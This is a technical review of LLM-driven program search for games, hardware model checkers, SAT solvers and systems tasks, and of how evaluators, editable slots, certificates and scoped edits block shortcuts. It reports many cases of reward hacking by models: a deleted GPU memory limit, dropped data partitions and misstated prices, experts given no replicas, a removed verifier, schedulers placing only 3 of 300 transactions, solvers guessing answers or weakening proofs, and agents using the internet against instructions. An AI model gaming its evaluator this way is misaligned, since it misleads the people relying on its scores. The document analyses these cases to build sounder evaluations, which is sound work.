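A policy can still return an illegal move, crash or run out of time. The weak Schur engine skips an illegal preference and tries the next one, while OptiArena counts the game as a failure. Either way, the program gains nothing by breaking the rules. Of the 60 programs selected from weak starts, 57 completed every held-out game, as did 58 of the 60 selected from competent starts. Among the weak-start programs, a Hex player written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the smallest share of its games, 62%. One 2048 player searched so deeply during development that it ran out of memory.

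Improving the programs' play was harder. Starting from weak programs, the models changed the code in 54 of 60 cases, but performance improved in only 21. Eleven of those improvements were in 2048, where the starting program did no search and followed a fixed order of preferred directions. The average scores make the gains look larger because they partly reflect what the starting program could already do. In Connect 4, Peng and Wang measured the share of moves that were optimal. The twelve models averaged 0.82, but the starting program already scored 0.81. Nine models matched that score exactly, and only two beat it.

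Some gains that look large also come from only a few extra wins. In Breakthrough, a score of 0 matches the weak program and a score of 1 matches the competent one. Two models scored 1.33, but the competent program had won only 12% of its games against the same opponent, so 1.33 means 8 wins in 50 games compared with the competent program's 6.

Improving competent programs was harder still. In 47 of 60 cases, the selected program was the unchanged original. Of the other 13, eight were better than the original and five were worse. The published results show a difference from the original in 33 cases, so at least 20 of these differences compare a program with itself and must come from chance or from variation in running time. In Connect 4, ten of the twelve models appear to have made the program worse, although only five edits across all the games were harmful. Most of the twelve comparisons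 would come out negative if they all used the same measurement of the original program and that measurement happened to be high.

Peng and Wang found one clear way that programs adapted to the evaluator. Connect 4 is solved, so a computer can determine the best moves in any position, but the opponent in the matches looked only a limited number of moves ahead. Five models raised their win rate against it from the weak start. Two of them did so with no change in their share of optimal moves, and one with a lower share, possibly because their programs had found weaknesses in that particular opponent.

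Every move in those games was legal and the opponent's code stayed hidden, but the program could still learn about the opponent through the results. Whether this counts as an invalid shortcut depends on the goal, because it is a good way to beat that opponent but the wins are poor evidence of general skill. Peng and Wang therefore used the share of optimal moves as their main measure for Connect 4, and they computed it only after the search had ended.

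To test whether models were relying on their familiarity with the games, they also rewrote the names and descriptions but kept the rules the same. This made no clear difference overall. Raising the number of edits to 10 or 15 didn't either, so a slightly longer search doesn't seem to be enough.

### A check that would miss copied cards

Players in OptiArena's games can see the whole board. Card games need stricter limits on what a program can see, and Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, which describes a system built on AlphaEvolve. Their models wrote parts of a C++ game-playing program, which the researchers trained on 50 games. A fixed engine combined the parts into a tree search, which simulates many continuations of a game and favors moves that lead to good results. If a part chose an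 illegal move during the simulation, the engine substituted the first legal one.

To search in a game such as poker, the program has to guess which cards the opponent holds. A function that Li and colleagues call a *resampler* takes the current game and returns a complete version of it, with guesses filled in for the hidden cards. The search repeats this many times so that its choice of move accounts for different possible hands.

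In the published code, the resampler receives the full game state, including the opponent's real cards, so a program could cheat by using them. Li and colleagues call this a primary failure mode when models write resamplers, and they test for it before a candidate can play. The test runs through 20 games and draws ten samples at each decision from the second step onwards. In every sample, the player must see exactly the same things as in the real game, have the same legal moves and still be the one to move. After a single mismatch, the candidate receives a penalty score lower than any it could get by playing, such as −1.5 in a game scored from −1 to 1.

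This check catches a resampler that changes the player's own hand or invents an impossible situation, but it wouldn't catch one that copied the real state. In Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the queen knows that the opponent has the jack or the king. A correct resampler would return each about half the time, or weight them by how the opponent has bet. One that copied the state would return the real card every time, and all ten samples would still match what the player sees. Copying the state takes a single line of code and is the correct behavior in games without hidden information.

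Fonseca's definition suggests a more direct test, which is to run the resampler with the same random seed on two games that differ only in the opponent's card. If the results differ, the hidden card has influenced the guess. This test can still miss leaks in situations it doesn't try, so it is safer to withhold the hidden cards altogether. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a forerunner of this system, has the equivalent function work from the player's own observations and actions. The paper also checks that a sample recreates what the player saw, which is enough with that input because the function has no real hand to copy.

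Li and colleagues state that their resamplers did not access hidden information, but their results don't settle whether the resamplers did so. They separately inspect the code of two other components for such access. They measured exploitability, which is how much an opponent could win by playing perfectly against the program's strategy. Adding the evolved resamplers to the evolved search and evaluation code raised average exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. The researchers attribute this to the resamplers' assumptions about how opponents bet, which a perfect opponent can exploit.

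A program that copied the hidden cards could produce the same pattern. For each situation a player could face, the researchers ran the search with just one arrangement of the hidden cards or dice, then applied the resulting strategy to every possible arrangement. A program that had planned against the one real hand would do badly against the others. In an ordinary match only the real hand counts, so the same leak would make the program look stronger.

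### When the model writes the legality check

In all the designs so far, people supplied the legality check. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a language model write it. They wanted to stop Gemini 2.5 Flash from making illegal moves, which had caused 78% of its losses in a chess competition. The model wrote one function, `is_legal_action`, that takes the text of the board and a proposed move and returns true or false, and another that proposes legal moves.

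During play, the language model suggests a move. If the generated check rejects it, the model gets a warning and tries again. A move that passes goes to the game environment, which has its own rules and makes the final decision. During training, the environment also reports errors in the generated code. The model receives up to five failed moves and rewrites the functions. Training continues until every move in a round is legal or time runs out, and it took 14.5 rounds on average. To make the task harder, Lou and colleagues removed the lists of valid moves that some games display.

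On new test runs, every move made with the generated code was legal in all 145 games. With the code's help, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. In actual play, however, some illegal moves got through in 7 of the 16 one-player games. In the fifteen puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, 96.6% of moves were legal.

This is probably because the check receives different moves in the two settings. Training rollouts, and apparently the test runs, used moves proposed by the generated code. In actual play, the language model proposes the moves, including mistakes that the code would never make. Consistent with this explanation, when Lou and colleagues let generated code choose every move, with no language model involved, every move was legal in all 16 games. These programs also earned a higher average reward than the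 much larger GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, 0.870 against 0.844.

A check can also be too strict. If a chess check rejected castling, every move that got through would still be legal, so the legality rate would be perfect, but the player could never castle. Lou and colleagues describe how the system corrects a check that accepts an illegal move, but they don't describe a correction for one that rejects a legal move. However, in the experiment where code chose every move, the training score included the game's reward, which gives some incentive to keep useful moves available.

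The model can't inflate its score by writing a careless check, because the environment also checks every move itself. In the terms used for the delivery van, the generated check is part of the policy, not the engine. If a designer relied on the generated check alone, the model would be writing part of its own evaluator, and any rule missing from that check would become a shortcut, as the uncounted parcels did.

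The evaluation still depends on the environment's rules, which people can also get wrong. Peng and Wang took many of their rules from OpenSpiel, an established open-source library of games, but wrote their own version of 2048. Before using it, they checked its legal moves, turn handling and scoring against a separate implementation of the same rules.

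## Editable slots in a hardware checker: IC3-Evolve

Checking a claim that a chip will never enter a faulty state is much harder than checking a game move against the rules, because the claim covers every possible sequence of inputs. *IC3-Evolve* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) let a language model rewrite parts of a program that makes such claims. Separate tools then checked the evidence for each answer, so a patch could not succeed by giving wrong answers quickly.

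### What a hardware model checker decides

A digital circuit stores its state in one-bit memory cells. At each clock tick, the stored bits and the current inputs determine the next state. A *hardware model checker* takes a circuit, its starting state and a description of the bad states. It returns UNSAFE if some sequence of inputs leads from the starting state to a bad state, and SAFE if none does. Simulation can find a bad state but can rarely rule one out, since a circuit with 100 memory cells has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states.

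In a small invented example, a three-bit counter should run from 0 to 5 and then return to 0. State 7 is bad. State 6 would lead to 7, but no other state leads to 6, so the right answer is SAFE.

IC3, a widely used model-checking algorithm, can prove this without listing the reachable states. It keeps a series of sets called *frames*. Frame 0 holds the starting state, and frame i must contain every state that the circuit can reach in i steps or fewer. A frame may also contain unreachable states, which IC3 removes when they get in the way. It puts each question about the circuit to a SAT solver. On the counter, a run could go like this:

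1. Frame 1 starts with every state except 7. IC3 asks whether any of them leads to 7, and the solver returns 6.
2. IC3 asks whether frame 0 leads to 6. It doesn't, because 0 leads only to 1, so IC3 may remove 6 from frame 1.
3. IC3 tries to remove similar states with the same rule. In binary, 4, 5, 6 and 7 are the numbers that start with 1. Frame 0 leads to none of them, so one short rule removes them all, and frame 1 becomes 0 to 3.
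4. Frame 2 also starts with every state except 7, and the solver returns 6 again. The short rule would now be wrong, because 3 is in frame 1 and leads to 4. IC3 therefore removes only 6, and frame 2 becomes 0 to 5.
5. Frame 3 ends up as 0 to 5 too. Two neighboring frames are now equal, and IC3 answers SAFE.

The set from 0 to 5 is an *inductive invariant*. It contains the starting state and no bad state, and no step leads out of it, so the circuit can never reach a bad state. If IC3 had instead traced 6 back to the starting state, it would have found a route to the bad state and returned UNSAFE.

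A more cautious choice in step 3, removing only 6, would have made frames 1 and 2 equal and saved a frame, but the answer would have been the same. Most design choices in IC3 likewise affect the amount of work rather than the answer. They determine which state to work on next, how many similar states to remove at once, and how much effort to spend before moving on. These choices cannot make an answer wrong as long as the solver confirms every removal and IC3 answers SAFE only when two properly built frames match, but a patch that skips one of those confirmations can produce a wrong answer.

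### The slots and the two agents

Miao and colleagues started from IC3ref, a simple textbook implementation. They divided the choices that affect speed into four *slots*, each a list of files and functions that the model may edit:

- **The work queue:** which state to try to exclude next, and when to postpone a difficult one.
- **Predecessors:** how far to widen a state that leads towards a bad one into a group of similar states.
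- **Exclusions:** how many states to remove with one rule, as in step 3.
- **Pushing:** when to try to carry a rule over from one frame to the next.

A fifth category allows small changes across several slots.

Two agents, both running GPT-5-Codex, work in a loop. The programmer agent writes a patch of at most 80 added lines in at most three files, with a hypothesis about its effect and a fallback plan. The evaluator agent builds the new version, runs the checks and the benchmark, and compares the outcome with the hypothesis. A version that passes every check and improves the score without unacceptable losses elsewhere becomes the new *champion*, the starting point for the next patch. Otherwise the system returns to the old champion.

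The evaluator also suggests next moves. Each suggestion names a slot and a direction, with estimates of confidence, risk and cost, and a fixed formula ranks them:

score = w₁ × confidence − w₂ × risk − w₃ × cost

For the first 100 of 200 rounds, the system opened one slot at a time and moved on after several failures in a row. After that it used a rule called Compass & Jump, which normally opens only the slot of the best suggestion but sometimes opens two or three together. The probability of opening several slots falls while the score is improving steadily and rises when progress stalls.

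The first three accepted patches, all of which concerned pushing, show what a slot permits. The first recorded how often pushing succeeded and delayed a slow clean-up until some rule had moved forward, but it barely changed the score. The second used similar records to skip frames where pushing kept failing, and the third gave more attempts to frames with recent successes. Together they reduced the number of timeouts on 100 circuits from 25 to 21. None of these patches could produce a wrong answer, because a rule that stays behind only leaves the next frame larger than necessary.

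The slots themselves don't guarantee this. The programmer's prompt includes an instruction to stay within the slot "unless strictly necessary", and Miao and colleagues don't describe any program that enforces the limit. The prompt also permits edits to `main.cpp`, which returns the verdict. Miao and colleagues state that the slots control only where the model edits and that correctness depends on the outside checks.

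### Evidence for each answer

When the solver answers UNSAFE, it must supply a trace that gives the starting state and the inputs at each step. A separate simulator, AIGSIM, replays the trace and checks that it ends in a bad state. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) compares such a trace to a test vector, a prepared list of inputs for a circuit.

For a SAFE answer, the solver must supply its invariant, and a tool called Certifaiger checks it. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) names the three central checks:

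1. **Initiation:** the set contains every starting state.
2. **Consistency:** it contains no bad state.
3. **Consecution:** no step of the circuit leads out of it.

Each check is a single SAT query and is much easier than finding the invariant. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general format in which the certificate is itself a circuit. Two further SAT checks confirm that this circuit follows the original one, and a last check rules out circular definitions in its starting state.

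Both tools work from the original circuit, so a patch gains nothing by simplifying the solver's own copy. The table-reordering task in *AgentDiscover* had no such check against the input.

### A patch that answers SAFE too early

Before IC3 pushes a rule into the next frame, it uses the solver to check whether the rule still holds there. If a patch removed this check to save time, IC3 would push the rule excluding 4 to 7 from frame 1 into frame 2 on the counter. Both frames would then contain 0 to 3, so the program would report SAFE one frame early.

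SAFE happens to be correct for this counter. But if a design error made 5 lead to 6 instead of 0, the counter would reach 7 in seven steps, and the right answer would be UNSAFE. The patched program would still answer SAFE after two frames, without checking that far.

The patch compiles, and the program exits normally with the code for SAFE. Certifaiger then receives the set from 0 to 3. The set contains the starting state and excludes 7, but it fails the consecution check because 3 leads to 4. One failure is enough to reject a patch, however fast it is. No other certificate could support SAFE for the faulty counter, because any set that contains 0 and passes the consecution check must also contain 7. Certifaiger would also reject the patch on the correct counter, where SAFE is the right answer, because the certificate would still be invalid.

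Such a patch would have done well on the score alone. Miao and colleagues used PAR2, the average solving time with each timeout counted as twice the 1,800-second limit, or 3,600 seconds. IC3ref left 25 of the 100 search circuits unsolved and scored 1,051 seconds. Without the checks, a patch that answered SAFE after one second on those 25 would have scored about 151, far better than the final program's 491.

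The checks don't require a certificate for a circuit that times out, so a program that never answered would pass them, but with the worst possible score. The checks confirm only the answers a program has already given, so the greater risk is an error that appears only after 1,800 seconds or on other circuits. Miao and colleagues describe the checks as part of the search, but don't say whether they also applied them to the final results on new circuits.

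Users can close this gap by checking every answer they rely on. HWMCC (2025), the Hardware Model Checking Competition, does this in its main hardware track. It allows one hour for solving and ten for validation, and counts an answer only if validation succeeds. Froleyks and colleagues report that checking all the certificates from rIC3, the 2024 winner, added 34% to its total running time. Almost all of that came from SAFE answers, which are harder to check than traces.

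During the search, the checks rejected a patch that would have become the champion on score alone. In rounds 93 and 94, the programmer proposed a new way to clean up learned rules. It solved nine more circuits, but its evidence failed validation. Miao and colleagues don't say whether its answers were wrong or only its certificates. They also didn't continue the search from this patch, so we don't know how it would have affected later rounds.

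Software written by people commonly fails this way too. Froleyks and colleagues report that 44 of 1,536 certificates in the 2024 competition were invalid. Eight of the invalid certificates were traces that supposedly led to bad states in circuits that other programs had proved safe. In tests before the competition, every entrant initially produced invalid certificates. The rejected patch may have contained an ordinary bug like these, which selection would have kept because it raised the score.

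### How much the search improved the checker

Miao and colleagues tested the final program on the 100 public circuits used in the search, another 100 public circuits and 302 industrial ones. The table gives the number of circuits solved and, in parentheses, the PAR2 score in seconds, where lower is better.

| Program | Search circuits (100) | New public circuits (100) | Industrial circuits (302) |
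|---|---|---|---|
| IC3ref, the starting point | 75 (1,051) | 75 (1,068) | 187 (1,403) |
| IC3ref with CaDiCaL | 85 (719) | 85 (732) | 198 (1,302) |
| ABC | 86 (666) | 88 (619) | 185 (1,418) |
| rIC3 with CaDiCaL | 86 (640) | 89 (524) | 182 (1,450) |
| IC3-Evolve | 92 (491) | 94 (465) | 225 (1,044) |

The final program uses CaDiCaL, a stronger SAT solver than the one in IC3ref, so the second row is the fairer baseline. Switching the solver alone accounts for 10 of the 19 extra circuits solved on the new public set. The remaining gain of nine is slightly larger than the gain of seven on the search circuits, so the program doesn't seem to have adapted to the circuits it was scored on.

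The program solved 27 more industrial circuits than that baseline. It solved 29 more SAFE circuits but two fewer UNSAFE ones (36 instead of 38), so on this set it would not have helped an engineer who mainly wants to find bugs.

Miao and colleagues tested whether several slots were necessary by running separate searches with only one slot open in each. The resulting checkers solved between 75 and 84 of the new public circuits. A checker that combined the best single-slot patches solved 85, while the one from the full search solved 94. They conclude that the choices interact and that a search has to tune them together.

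That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Miao and colleagues don't say which SAT solver the single-slot versions used. If they used the original one, much of the difference comes from CaDiCaL, since unmodified IC3ref with CaDiCaL also solves 85. Results also seem to vary a lot between runs. A full search restricted to pushing ended at 1,016 seconds on the search circuits, although the main run had reached 943 by round 13 with patches to the same slot.

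### SATLUTION: editing a whole solver

The same kind of check can support much larger edits. In SATLUTION (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*), Claude models edit whole SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. The search started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition and ran for 70 cycles.

SAT solvers can supply evidence for either answer. If a formula has a solution, the solver prints it and a checker substitutes the values into the formula. If the formula has no solution, the solver writes a proof in a format called DRAT, a list of small steps ending in a contradiction, and a checker verifies each step.

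Each SATLUTION version had to pass two stages before its speed was measured. It first had to compile and run on 115 simple formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer. It then ran on a larger set with known answers, where checkers examined every solution and proof. If it passed both stages, 800 machines timed it on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition.

The system used written rules instead of slots. They prohibited optimizations for particular formulas, guesses about the answer, external libraries and running several solvers side by side. Scripts searched the code for forbidden patterns, and the system added new rules after failures. Yu and colleagues consider the initial rules essential. In a preliminary run of 20 cycles without them, seven cycles failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some versions stopped early and guessed that a formula had a solution, or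 weakened the code that wrote proofs.

Problems continued with the rules in place, though the checks caught them. Eleven versions crashed on some formulas, four failed the correctness or proof checks, and nine were significantly slower. The agents often struggled without supervision. People had to fix crashes and wrong answers, and in later stages they also supplied many of the higher-level ideas.

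On the 2025 competition's formulas, which were not used in the search, the three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344. The official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had also been developed with the help of language models, although Yu and colleagues describe the result as a victory over human-designed solvers.

Even with valid proofs, Yu and colleagues feared tricks aimed at the PAR2 score, so they withheld it from the agents until after cycle 33. Before then, the agents mostly worked on formulas without a solution, which increased the total number solved. Once the agents saw PAR2 and more detailed timings, they shifted to formulas with a solution, which count slightly more in that score. A proof checker doesn't affect which kind of improvement the search pursues, because every answer could be correct in either case.

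### Whether certificates make slots unnecessary

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) make the strongest case for dropping the slots. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write SAT solvers from scratch, each for a single family of formulas. One solver recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves that the board has too few rows. The researchers covered 189 families in three proof formats, for 567 runs. The best new solver for each family beat the strongest of four past competition winners on 121 families. The geometric mean improvement was 12-fold, or 5-fold including the time to check the answers.

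The model could write any algorithm, and nobody had to trust the code because checkers examined every answer. So when answers come with good certificates, a narrow editable region seems unnecessary for preventing wrong answers from earning a score.

Certificates don't prevent the other kinds of shortcut. Green and colleagues found that seven of the 567 runs had broken the rules by using the internet or including an existing solver in the submission. A borrowed solver still produces valid proofs, so the researchers caught these runs by having language models read the transcripts and code, then reviewing the flagged cases themselves. They had told the agents not to use the internet but left the network connected so that agents could install software. No agent tried to install any, so cutting the connection would not have hindered them.

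A checker that memorizes the 100 search circuits can also produce valid evidence, since Certifaiger would accept stored invariants for all of them. A limit of 80 lines per patch makes it harder to store them. Green and colleagues used the prompt to prohibit memorization and also withheld 20% of the formulas in each family from the agents.

The certificates themselves cause some of the problems. For one family, the model found a quick way to generate proofs that took very long to check. Its solver was 917 times as fast as the baseline without checking time, but about 3.6 times slower with it. A bug in one of the proof tools also led to six false rejections when the researchers tried solvers on formulas from other families. The same experiment exposed a real error in a solver for circuit-routing formulas, which read its input in blocks and could lose a minus sign at the edge of a block. The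 solver had passed its earlier tests, and the checker caught the error only because it was still examining every answer.

A program must also be able to produce certificates. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a complete SMT solver, a relative of a SAT solver that also handles conditions such as equations. Producing proofs was the hardest part. It took a lot of human guidance and still failed on some problems.

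Slots also make the result easier for people to understand. Miao and colleagues could explain each of the three pushing patches in a few lines and measure what it contributed. SATLUTION added more than 10,000 lines to its starting code, and Yu and colleagues report that the changes are too entangled to measure the effect of any one of them. The effect of slots on performance is unclear because, although systems researchers have compared scoped edits with full rewrites, neither Miao and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tried both on the same solver.

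## Scoped edits against full rewrites: the Berkeley systems studies

The comparison of scoped edits with full rewrites comes from the December 2025 study that also produced the policy for cheap cloud machines. Cheng and colleagues at UC Berkeley gave their ten problems to three open-source search frameworks: OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve. They ran each framework on each problem three times with GPT-5 and three times with a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, for a total of 180 runs.

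The Berkeley researchers report four shortcuts and recommend restricting edits to prevent reward hacking. But one of the four, in a load balancer, would have got past any restriction on edits.

### Two ways to return code

In a scoped edit, the model outputs only the lines to be replaced and the new lines, and fixed code makes the swap. The prompt in *LEVI* (2026), another search framework, instructs the model to copy the old lines exactly, including spaces, and to keep blocks to at most 5 to 20 lines. In a full rewrite, the model outputs the whole file again, including the lines it was supposed to leave alone.

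The protection comes from a pair of comments in the source code that mark where the editable block begins and ends, together with code that refuses changes outside it. The search-and-replace format alone does not provide this protection, because an edit can in principle hit any line. *LEVI* uses the format because rewriting a large file is wasteful. Cheng and colleagues treat the format and the block as one thing, "diff-based" edits, but one can appear without the other. The default prompt described in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* shows the edit format but does not mention the markers.

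### A deleted memory limit

The Prism task is to place several language models on a shared set of GPUs. Each GPU's memory holds the models placed on it, and the rest is working memory for users' requests. The program tries to reduce the load on the most crowded GPU, the one with the highest rate of requests per unit of free memory.

In an OpenEvolve run with full rewrites, the model deleted the variable that held the GPU's memory limit. Using a variable that doesn't exist raises an error in Python, but the new program caught the error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. Cheng and colleagues don't print the code. An invented version could look like this:

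```python
# before
GPU_MEMORY = 80                  # gigabytes; meant to stay fixed

def fits(model, gpu):
    return gpu.used + model.size <= GPU_MEMORY

# after a full rewrite
def fits(model, gpu):
    try:
        return gpu.used + model.size <= GPU_MEMORY
    except NameError:            # the limit no longer exists
        return True
```

Every model now fits on every GPU. Cheng and colleagues point out that under scoped edits the limit could sit outside the editable block, where the LLM couldn't delete it. But in this sketch, if the body of `fits` is editable, the LLM can get the same effect by writing `return True`. A protected limit helps only if protected code also applies it, for example by adding up the model sizes on each GPU after the program finishes.

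*CORAL* (2026), which tested a later search system on the same tasks, found another gap in the released Prism evaluator. The evaluator skipped any test case on which the program crashed or timed out, so a program that failed the hard cases could be scored on the easy ones alone.

### Data that never left

In Cloudcast, a program plans how to copy a dataset from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. Cloud companies charge for data that leaves a region, so it is often cheaper to send one copy to an intermediate region with low fees and distribute it from there. The dataset travels in parts called partitions.

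The model was supposed to improve only one function, `find_path()`. Full rewrites also let it change the surrounding code, and it left out some of the partitions, which cut costs by 90%. The best legitimate plans cost about 31% less than sending a separate copy to every destination.

Whether a marked block would prevent this depends on what the function returns. If fixed code calls `find_path()` for every partition and destination, checks that each path reaches its destination, and sends the data itself, the function can't lose a partition, just as the delivery policy can't lose a parcel. But if the function returns a plan for the whole broadcast, it can leave out partitions without changing any code outside its block.

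A complete plan can also contain false prices. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, audited later searches on the Cloudcast task. They found that the simulator read the price of each connection from the submitted plan, not from the network description it had given the program. Some plans delivered everything but were charged a fraction of the true price. Rerunning them reproduced the false price exactly, so the error could be found only by comparing the plans with the original network. To prevent this, fixed code should look up the prices in its own copy of the network description.

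### The load balancer that dropped its experts

Some large language models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. Heavily used experts need several copies, or replicas. In the Expert Parallelism Load Balancing (EPLB) task, the program decides how many replicas each expert gets and which GPUs hold them. Half of the score depends on how fast the program makes that decision. The other half is balance, the average number of tokens per GPU divided by the number on the busiest GPU, so a perfect balance is 1.

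The model achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues later required every expert to receive at least one replica.

An invented example shows why the trick raised the score. Four experts receive 50, 30, 15 and 5 tokens, and two GPUs have room for two replicas each. The best arrangement that keeps every expert puts the 50 with the 5 and the 30 with the 15. The GPUs then handle 55 and 45 tokens, which gives a balance of 50/55, or 0.91. A cheating program fills all four places with replicas of the busiest expert. Each GPU then handles 25 tokens and the balance is a perfect 1, but the other 50 tokens go unprocessed because their experts are on neither GPU.

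This works only if the evaluator ignores the missing experts. *CORAL* found that the released EPLB evaluator did, skipping experts without replicas instead of penalizing the imbalance. That version apparently lacked the repair.

Restricting edits to a marked block would not have stopped this program. The program is supposed to choose the number of replicas, so the model can cheat within the code it is allowed to edit. Only a check on the result or a different interface would stop this. For example, fixed code could first place one replica of every expert and let the policy distribute only the remaining places, so that the policy could not drop an expert.

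### A team without its verifier

The multi-agent task is to improve a team of language-model agents that write software together. An automatic annotator counts the team's failures, including those of coordination and verification, and the score is 1/(1 + failures). A team with one coordination failure and three verification failures scores 1/5. Removing its verifier eliminates the three verification failures and raises the score to 1/2, although the software is no better.

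One search removed the verifier. The main text of the December study mentions only that some candidates bypassed a stage of the evaluation. The study's first version, *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, October 2025), also mentions a required stage in the algorithm. These may all describe the same incident.

The appendix compares three searches with different permissions, judged by how often the agents completed programming tasks:

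| What the search could change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting program) | 40% |
| The agents' definitions and how they communicate | 47% |
| Verification and communication steps, with new ones allowed | 53% |
| The number and types of agents | 30% |

This is the closest either version comes to an experiment on the size of the editable region, and it suggests that an intermediate size worked best. The evidence is thin, because Cheng and colleagues mention GPT-5 only for the search that reached 53%, so the model may have differed between searches, and they don't report how many times they ran each one.

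### What would have stopped each shortcut

| Shortcut | A narrower editable region | A check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prism: memory limit deleted | Stops the deletion, but not a policy that ignores the limit | Add up the model sizes on each GPU |
| Cloudcast: partitions not sent | Stops it if fixed code sends every partition | Confirm that all data reaches all destinations |
| EPLB: experts dropped | Does not stop it | Confirm that every expert has a replica |
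| Multi-agent: verifier removed | Stops it if the list of agents is fixed | Test the software that the agents write |

A check on the result would have caught all four. In a later summary, Cheng and colleagues call a flawed evaluator "the primary cause of flawed solutions".

The case for scoped edits is that nobody had written these checks in advance. A designer has to think of a missing partition before writing a check for it, while a fixed loop over the partitions protects against the problem even if the designer never considered it.

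### "Correctness by construction"

Cheng and colleagues are right that restricted edits leave the evaluator with fewer violations to catch, but their claim that these edits enforce "correctness by construction" is too strong. The phrase fits the weak Schur engine, where fixed code tested every placement, but a marked block guarantees only that the code outside it stays unchanged. If that code tests nothing, as with the missing experts, the result can still be wrong.

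They also compare a limit on the number of changed lines to a *KL penalty* in reinforcement learning. There, a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and a large update based on a few lucky trials can ruin it. Some training methods therefore maximize

reward − β × KL(old policy, new policy),

where KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities of each action are from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A limit on changed lines would similarly keep each program close to its parent.

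Unlike KL, which measures behavior, a line count measures only text. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) calls the size of an edit an unreliable proxy for the change in behavior. A small edit can alter nearly every action, while a larger rewrite can alter none. For example, changing one line in the body of `fits` to `return True` lifts the memory limit everywhere, while renaming every variable in a file would leave the program's behavior unchanged. *ELMER* instead trains a model to make changes of a requested strength, measured by what the program does.

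Small changes also add up. A limit of 20 lines per round allows up to 2,000 changed lines over 100 rounds, whereas a marked block confines edits to the same part of the program in every round. A limit on total program length is more useful against hard-coded answers, because they take up space. Cheng and colleagues recommend a penalty on lines of code for this purpose.

### How often full rewrites lead to hacking

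Cheng and colleagues state that full rewrites make reward hacking significantly more frequent and more subtle, but they give no rates for full rewrites or scoped edits. In an appendix, they use a language model to judge 420 search records and sort the failures into runtime errors, stalled searches and flawed algorithms. The October version gives figures for these groups, but the December version does not. About a third of the failures were runtime errors, roughly half were stalled searches, and the remaining sixth or so were flawed algorithms, a group that includes reward hacking, overfitting, ignored constraints and shallow optimizations. Neither version breaks the failures down by scoped edits and full rewrites.

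The published settings don't settle the question either. They disable full rewrites for OpenEvolve, so the Prism example seems to come from additional runs, and the researchers don't say how many. ShinkaEvolve is set to make scoped edits 60% of the time, full rewrites 30%, and combinations of programs 10%. Counting the hacks from each type of change within the ShinkaEvolve runs would have been a direct test, since the model, task and evaluator would have been the same.

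Other researchers could still make such a count. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) released the full source code of 10,672 programs from 121 runs, some with scoped edits and some with full rewrites. But the tasks are mathematical constructions and programming contests, so the count might not apply to systems problems.

Oved and colleagues do report rates, though not by type of edit. They examined the best program from each of 120 runs per task, in which GPT-5 mini worked for 200 rounds:

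- **Prism:** 22 of the 120 failed a check on how many requests they served. The scorer accepted programs that served as few as 2%.
- **Cloudcast:** of the 113 programs that the researchers could rerun, two sent no data and two misstated their prices.
- **Transaction scheduling:** three of the 120 scheduled only a few of the 300 database transactions they were given.
- **Two geometry problems:** none of the 240 cheated. The evaluators for these problems check the output.

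The three transaction schedulers distorted the results more than their number would suggest. According to *CORAL*, the score for this task is 1,000,000/(1 + m), where m is the time the schedule takes. The highest score in the audit, 21,277, therefore corresponds to a schedule of 46 time units, but the program that produced it had placed only 3 of the 300 transactions. The best complete schedules scored about 4,400, or roughly 226 time units. In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked programs all used this exploit. The audit reduced one search method's apparent advantage over independent sampling (writing each program from scratch) from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

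The rates also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 best transaction schedulers dropped anything, although three Cloudcast programs misstated their prices.

Scoped edits don't seem to have held back results in the Berkeley study. OpenEvolve, with full rewrites turned off, had the best average in about half of the 20 combinations of problem and model, more than ShinkaEvolve or GEPA. Cheng and colleagues also credit scoped edits with simpler code that copes better with noisy data, in a task where programs repair faulty network measurements. OpenEvolve's programs for this task averaged 230 lines, against 463 for ShinkaEvolve and 634 for GEPA. With Gemini, OpenEvolve scored highest on the task, at 0.954 against 0.918 and 0.850, but with GPT-5 the three frameworks were within 0.014 of each other, less than the variation between runs. The frameworks also choose parents and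 write prompts differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of scoped edits.

### Starting narrow, and what to leave in the file

Cheng and colleagues advise starting with scoped edits and moving to full rewrites when the search needs programs with a more varied structure. They recommend first removing from the file any code that the search doesn't need. Removing this code may matter more than the choice of edit, because a full rewrite can't delete the memory limit or the loop over partitions if they are in a separate file that the model can't change. They also suggest scoring properties such as correctness and robustness as well as speed, and adding tests designed to expose cheating.

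Hiding code can also improve the search. In Cloudcast, when the prompt showed the simulator's internals and routine code for managing state, the model wasted rounds adjusting details unrelated to routing. Cheng and colleagues found it better to show only the signature of the target function and a few helpers, such as one that returns the network with its costs. The FunSearch skeleton helped the search in a similar way.

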